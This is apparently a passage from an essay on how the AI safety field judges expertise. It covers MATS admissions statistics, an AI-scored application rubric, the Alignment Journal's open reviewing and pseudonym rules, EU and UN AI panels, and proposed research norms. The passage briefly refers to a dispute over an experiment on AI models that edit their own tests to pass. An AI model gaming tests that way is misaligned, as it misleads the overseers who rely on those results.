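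Applicants for winter 2027 described their background, named two referees, answered written questions and took a 20-minute test of reasoning about numbers, probabilities and shapes. Those who want to run experiments then take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. After that, mentors read the applications for their own projects, often interview applicants or set them further tasks, and rank those they would like to work with.

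About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, a little over 5 per cent. These figures come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions data that is not on MATS's site. Its conclusions sometimes contradict its tables, so the tables deserve more trust. MATS gives a similar acceptance rate, 4 to 7 per cent, in its advice to applicants.

In that round an AI model screened the applications and scored the ones that passed. For experimental work the score was

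score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the mark for technical skill came from machine learning engineering, 30 per cent from software engineering and 20 per cent from mathematics. The research mark also fell, to as little as 60 per cent of its value, if the applicant's past research was far from their chosen projects. The 600 or so applicants with the highest scores went on to the mentors.

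Suppose the marks are out of ten. Software engineering makes up about a tenth of the total, so if the engineer's ten years of building tests earn him a 10 and another applicant gets a 5, he gains half a point on her. If both get 6 for research, but hers is directly relevant and his is distant, she gains 1.2 points on him. The formula gives no marks for a degree, but half the marks are for research, which doctoral students do full-time and engineers do in their spare time. He would improve his chances more by publishing a small experiment on models that edit their tests than by becoming a better programmer.

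### What the scores predict

For several years, many MATS mentors relied on a commercial coding test. In each of three cohorts, applicants who did well on it were much more likely to get in, but among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The analyst recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because few applicants who failed the test were admitted and rated. If more had been, they might have struggled.

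The application as a whole did not predict mentors' ratings well either, accounting for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of their variation in the three cohorts the analyst examined. Each calculation used fewer than 70 fellows, so the differences between cohorts may be due to chance. The ratings are also a rough measure, since mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to give high marks for everything, and many had chosen the people they were rating. An editor can take a MATS fellowship as good evidence that someone came out ahead of many other applicants, but as weaker evidence of how good their research will be.

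MATS tells applicants that strong, specific references from known researchers count for a lot. According to the analysis, a referee at an AI safety organisation helped an applicant more than any other kind of referee. Applicants with such a referee also got slightly better ratings later, but other parts of their applications explained most of the difference. The analyst still recommends pointing out these referees to mentors. This would be a mistake, because it would reward applicants for their connections on top of the marks their work had already earned. Mentors would learn more by asking every referee to describe one piece of work they had watched the applicant do.

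MATS staff are not experts in every branch of the subject, so they rely on what MATS calls a "chain of trust". For the winter 2024–25 programme they chose advisers, who chose mentors, who chose fellows. This procedure puts Miller and Pinto's regress into practice. MATS describes the chain openly, which helps, although it keeps advisers' comments on possible mentors confidential. But an outsider who thinks the advisers share a mistaken assumption can enter the chain only at the bottom, by convincing a mentor whom those advisers picked.

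### Who gets in and where they go

Most fellows for whom figures exist had no doctorate. According to MATS, 10 per cent of its winter 2023–24 cohort had a doctorate, 17 per cent had a master's as their highest degree, and 48 per cent were still studying. Among former fellows who answered a MATS survey published in 2024, 20 per cent had a doctorate, and the rest were split equally between master's and bachelor's degrees.

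The mix may have changed since. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that the share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20 to 28 per cent over the four cohorts before summer 2026. Its figures for summer 2026 add up to only 75 per cent, so they are not a reliable guide. In each of the four earlier cohorts, about 2 per cent of applicants had never been to college. MATS is therefore quite open to people without a doctorate. It is also formally open to people without any degree, but hardly any of them apply, and saying on its website that they can is unlikely to change that.

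According to MATS, 75 per cent of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and former fellows have helped to found organisations including Apollo Research. When the programme asked former fellows in 2025 what it had done for them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The write-up concludes that people named skills less often than connections and credentials. That is true only if the other three answers are combined (75 mentions), because skills were the most common single answer.

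The 123 people who replied were probably among the more successful fellows, so the survey can't show how much MATS helps the average one. It does suggest that the fellowship works as a credential, even though MATS issues no qualification. Each fellow also leaves with a mentor who can act as a referee, which helps most with the next application.

### Who reviews for the Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal does not require its authors to have a degree either, but at least four of its eight senior editors hold university posts, at MIT, Stanford, Toronto and University College London. Two others, Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, work outside universities. Kosoy was a research associate at MIRI, and Murfet held a permanent post in mathematics at Melbourne before he became head of research at Timaeus, another organisation that former MATS fellows helped to found. The journal's advisers include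 Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI.

At most journals, referees have to wait for an invitation. The Alignment Journal lists manuscripts under review on its homepage, and anyone with an account can volunteer to review one. Its organisers said in earlier published plans that they would assess volunteers on their research expertise, like any other candidate. They also use AI models to suggest reviewers, partly to find people outside the editors' usual networks. An editor can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few seconds. But the models rely on public information, so they would probably miss an engineer with little public work, who would have to volunteer.

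The organisers also intend to pay reviewers. Their first proposal was $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. Payment would make reviewing fairer to the engineer, who would do it in the evenings, while professors do it as part of a salaried job. But some government researchers and foreign students may not accept the money, and the organisers admit that editors might favour their friends.

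Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper, but the journal names them by default if it accepts the paper. One of them also writes a "reviewer abstract", a public guide to the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The organisers tried this with the proceedings of a 2025 conference. Daniel Herrmann signed the abstract for a paper about updateless decision theory, an idea that Wei Dai had proposed in response to Yudkowsky. Herrmann thought careful readers would find the paper rewarding, but warned that its theorems rely on strong assumptions and that the proofs might seem anticlimactic.

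A signed abstract also gives the reviewer a public record. Once an engineer has signed three or four, an editor elsewhere could judge his competence without asking where he studied. The weakness is that reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous, and the organisers concede that one could unfairly block a good paper without anyone finding out.

The engineer could submit a paper of his own, but his objection to the test-editing experiment would not be enough, because the journal looks for claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared. If he could show that no experiment of that design can distinguish a model that seeks rewards from one that follows its instructions, that result would be a candidate, since the journal welcomes refutations and negative results. In early October 2026, authors still needed an invitation, which they could request, but the journal planned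 to open submissions to everyone later that month.

### A preprint with a name on it

Suppose the engineer writes under a lasting pseudonym because his employer sells AI models. The Alignment Journal does not require authors to have connections, but it does require a preprint on one of five repositories. For his subject that means arXiv, where a first-time author generally needs an endorsement from an established author in the field. If he knows nobody suitable, he will have to ask strangers.

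The preprint also can't be anonymous, and the journal doesn't specify whether a pseudonym is enough. An editor could easily decide that a paper signed "nostalgebraist" breaks the rule. The journal makes exceptions for kinds of paper that a repository refuses, which helps with conceptual work, because since late 2025 arXiv's computer science section has taken position papers only after peer review elsewhere. But the journal makes no exception for authors who can't safely use their own names, so the engineer may have to choose between keeping his job and publishing his paper.

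The editors could check his name and employer in confidence to guard against hidden conflicts of interest, as any editor can with a pseudonymous contributor. The journal could allow this by adding one sentence to its rules.

### Panels that governments appoint

Official panels have more influence over policy than journals do, and their members have to satisfy politicians as well as scientists. The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel that can alert the European Commission to dangerous general-purpose models. Members must have expertise in AI, be independent of any company that provides AI systems, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Act does not require a degree, and it leaves the details of selection to the Commission, which must aim for a fair gender and geographical balance.

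The independence rule excludes people such as Evan Hubinger and Chris Olah, however much they know about Anthropic's models. The rule is sensible because panel members may help decide whether a company has broken the law. The panel can still question company staff as witnesses.

The United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The selection must consider expertise and balance regions and sexes, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. That last rule helps prevent a panel whose members all trained in the same few departments. It also means that a better-qualified American may lose a place to someone from a country with few AI researchers. That trade-off is fair if the panel is meant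 to represent people as well as find errors, two purposes that Kitcher separated.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel nominated by about 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The experts who write the report have the final say over its contents. An independent researcher who wants to join the panel would have to persuade their own government to nominate them.

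None of these arrangements clearly bars people without a doctorate, but an official who has to justify a choice to a minister will find a professor much easier to defend than Gwern. Organisers could make unusual choices easier to defend by publishing a sentence on each member stating which question they are there to judge and what work qualifies them. A panel that needs someone to judge forecasts of AI progress could then cite that member's forecasting record, which many professors don't have.

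### Rules of conduct in place of credentials

A research community could also set rules for how anybody must support a claim, instead of asking who is qualified. Navaie (2026) proposes eight such principles in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release their code and data, report failures and conflicts of interest, and keep a list of what they do not know. An independent team would try to disprove any major claim that a method is safe. The requirements would be stricter when the stakes are higher. Someone with an early idea would only have to label it as conjecture, list the uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A company that uses a result to justify releasing a model would normally have to follow all eight principles.

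The test-editing dispute shows the appeal of such a code. Under it, the researcher would have published her set-up and listed other explanations for the model's behaviour. The engineer could then have found the unlocked files in an afternoon, and neither would have needed a degree to settle the dispute.

Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five good practices. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. The sample was small, and one person did the checking. He then scored eight influential papers against the eight principles, and a second person scored three of them, agreeing on 83 per cent of the marks. In his table, the careful accounting of uncertainty scored near zero in every area. Navaie writes that independent verification did too, but in the table papers in three of the four areas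 averaged between 0.75 and 1 out of 2 for it.

He acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that higher-scoring papers hold up better. Until someone does, a moderator should treat the code as a good checklist, not proof of quality.

It would also be expensive. A self-taught researcher can release code for free but can't afford to hire a hostile team to replicate a result, and a company that follows the code alone loses time to its rivals. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on such tests, and that a lottery decide which claims go to an outside checker, so that authors can't steer their weakest work away from scrutiny.

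A lottery can choose which claim to check, but someone still has to decide who is competent to check it. When researchers want to keep dangerous details secret, the code requires a committee that includes an outside expert in the subject, but doesn't explain how to identify one. The problem of deciding who is qualified to choose the experts remains, though it is smaller here because many people can check a well-documented claim.

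Rules of conduct are most useful for deciding who gets a hearing, because a moderator can see whether a post includes its data and states its uncertainties without knowing who wrote it. These rules help much less with a bare estimate of extinction risk, since even a thoroughly documented estimate can be a guess.

### The equality test

MATS and the Alignment Journal judge work directly, through tests and manuscripts, which tracks ability better than a degree does. Connections still matter in MATS's references and in government nominations. Some of the journal's money comes from funds that specialise in AI safety, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This need not influence which papers it accepts, but authors who think such donors have distorted the field should be able to see that these donors help fund the journal.

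MATS has the clearest public route. Anyone can read the steps, apply, and apply again after a rejection, and the stipend and housing help people without savings. But the programme normally expects 40 hours a week for about three months, usually in person, which rules out many people with children or a job they can't leave. One mentor, Neel Nanda, has set applicants a research task of about 12 hours, which is a fair test of ability only for people who have the time. MATS now reduces the hours only for exceptionally strong candidates, but it could offer a few part-time places to people who can't move.

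An author who writes English poorly may get a fairer hearing at the journal than on LessWrong, because the journal plans to let authors use AI freely. MATS disqualifies applicants who have an AI model write any part of their application, even though a model scored the applications for summer 2026. If the scoring uses a fixed rubric, MATS could easily send all rejected applicants their marks to show them what to improve. The analysis found broadly similar outcomes for men and women across cohorts. MATS could test whether degrees affect offers by hiding them from mentors in a few projects and comparing the results.

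People who are rejected can challenge the journal's decisions more easily than those of the other institutions. The full board hears appeals, and an adviser who agrees to serve as ombudsman can hear complaints against the editors. Members of the Alignment Forum have no comparable outside check. MATS has a form that goes straight to its board of directors, and in its admissions analysis someone used the programme's own data to question its tests. People left off a government panel can hardly challenge the decision, because the official who made it seldom has to explain it. A panel could still invite written criticism of its drafts from anyone and publish its replies, so that people without a seat would at least get an answer.
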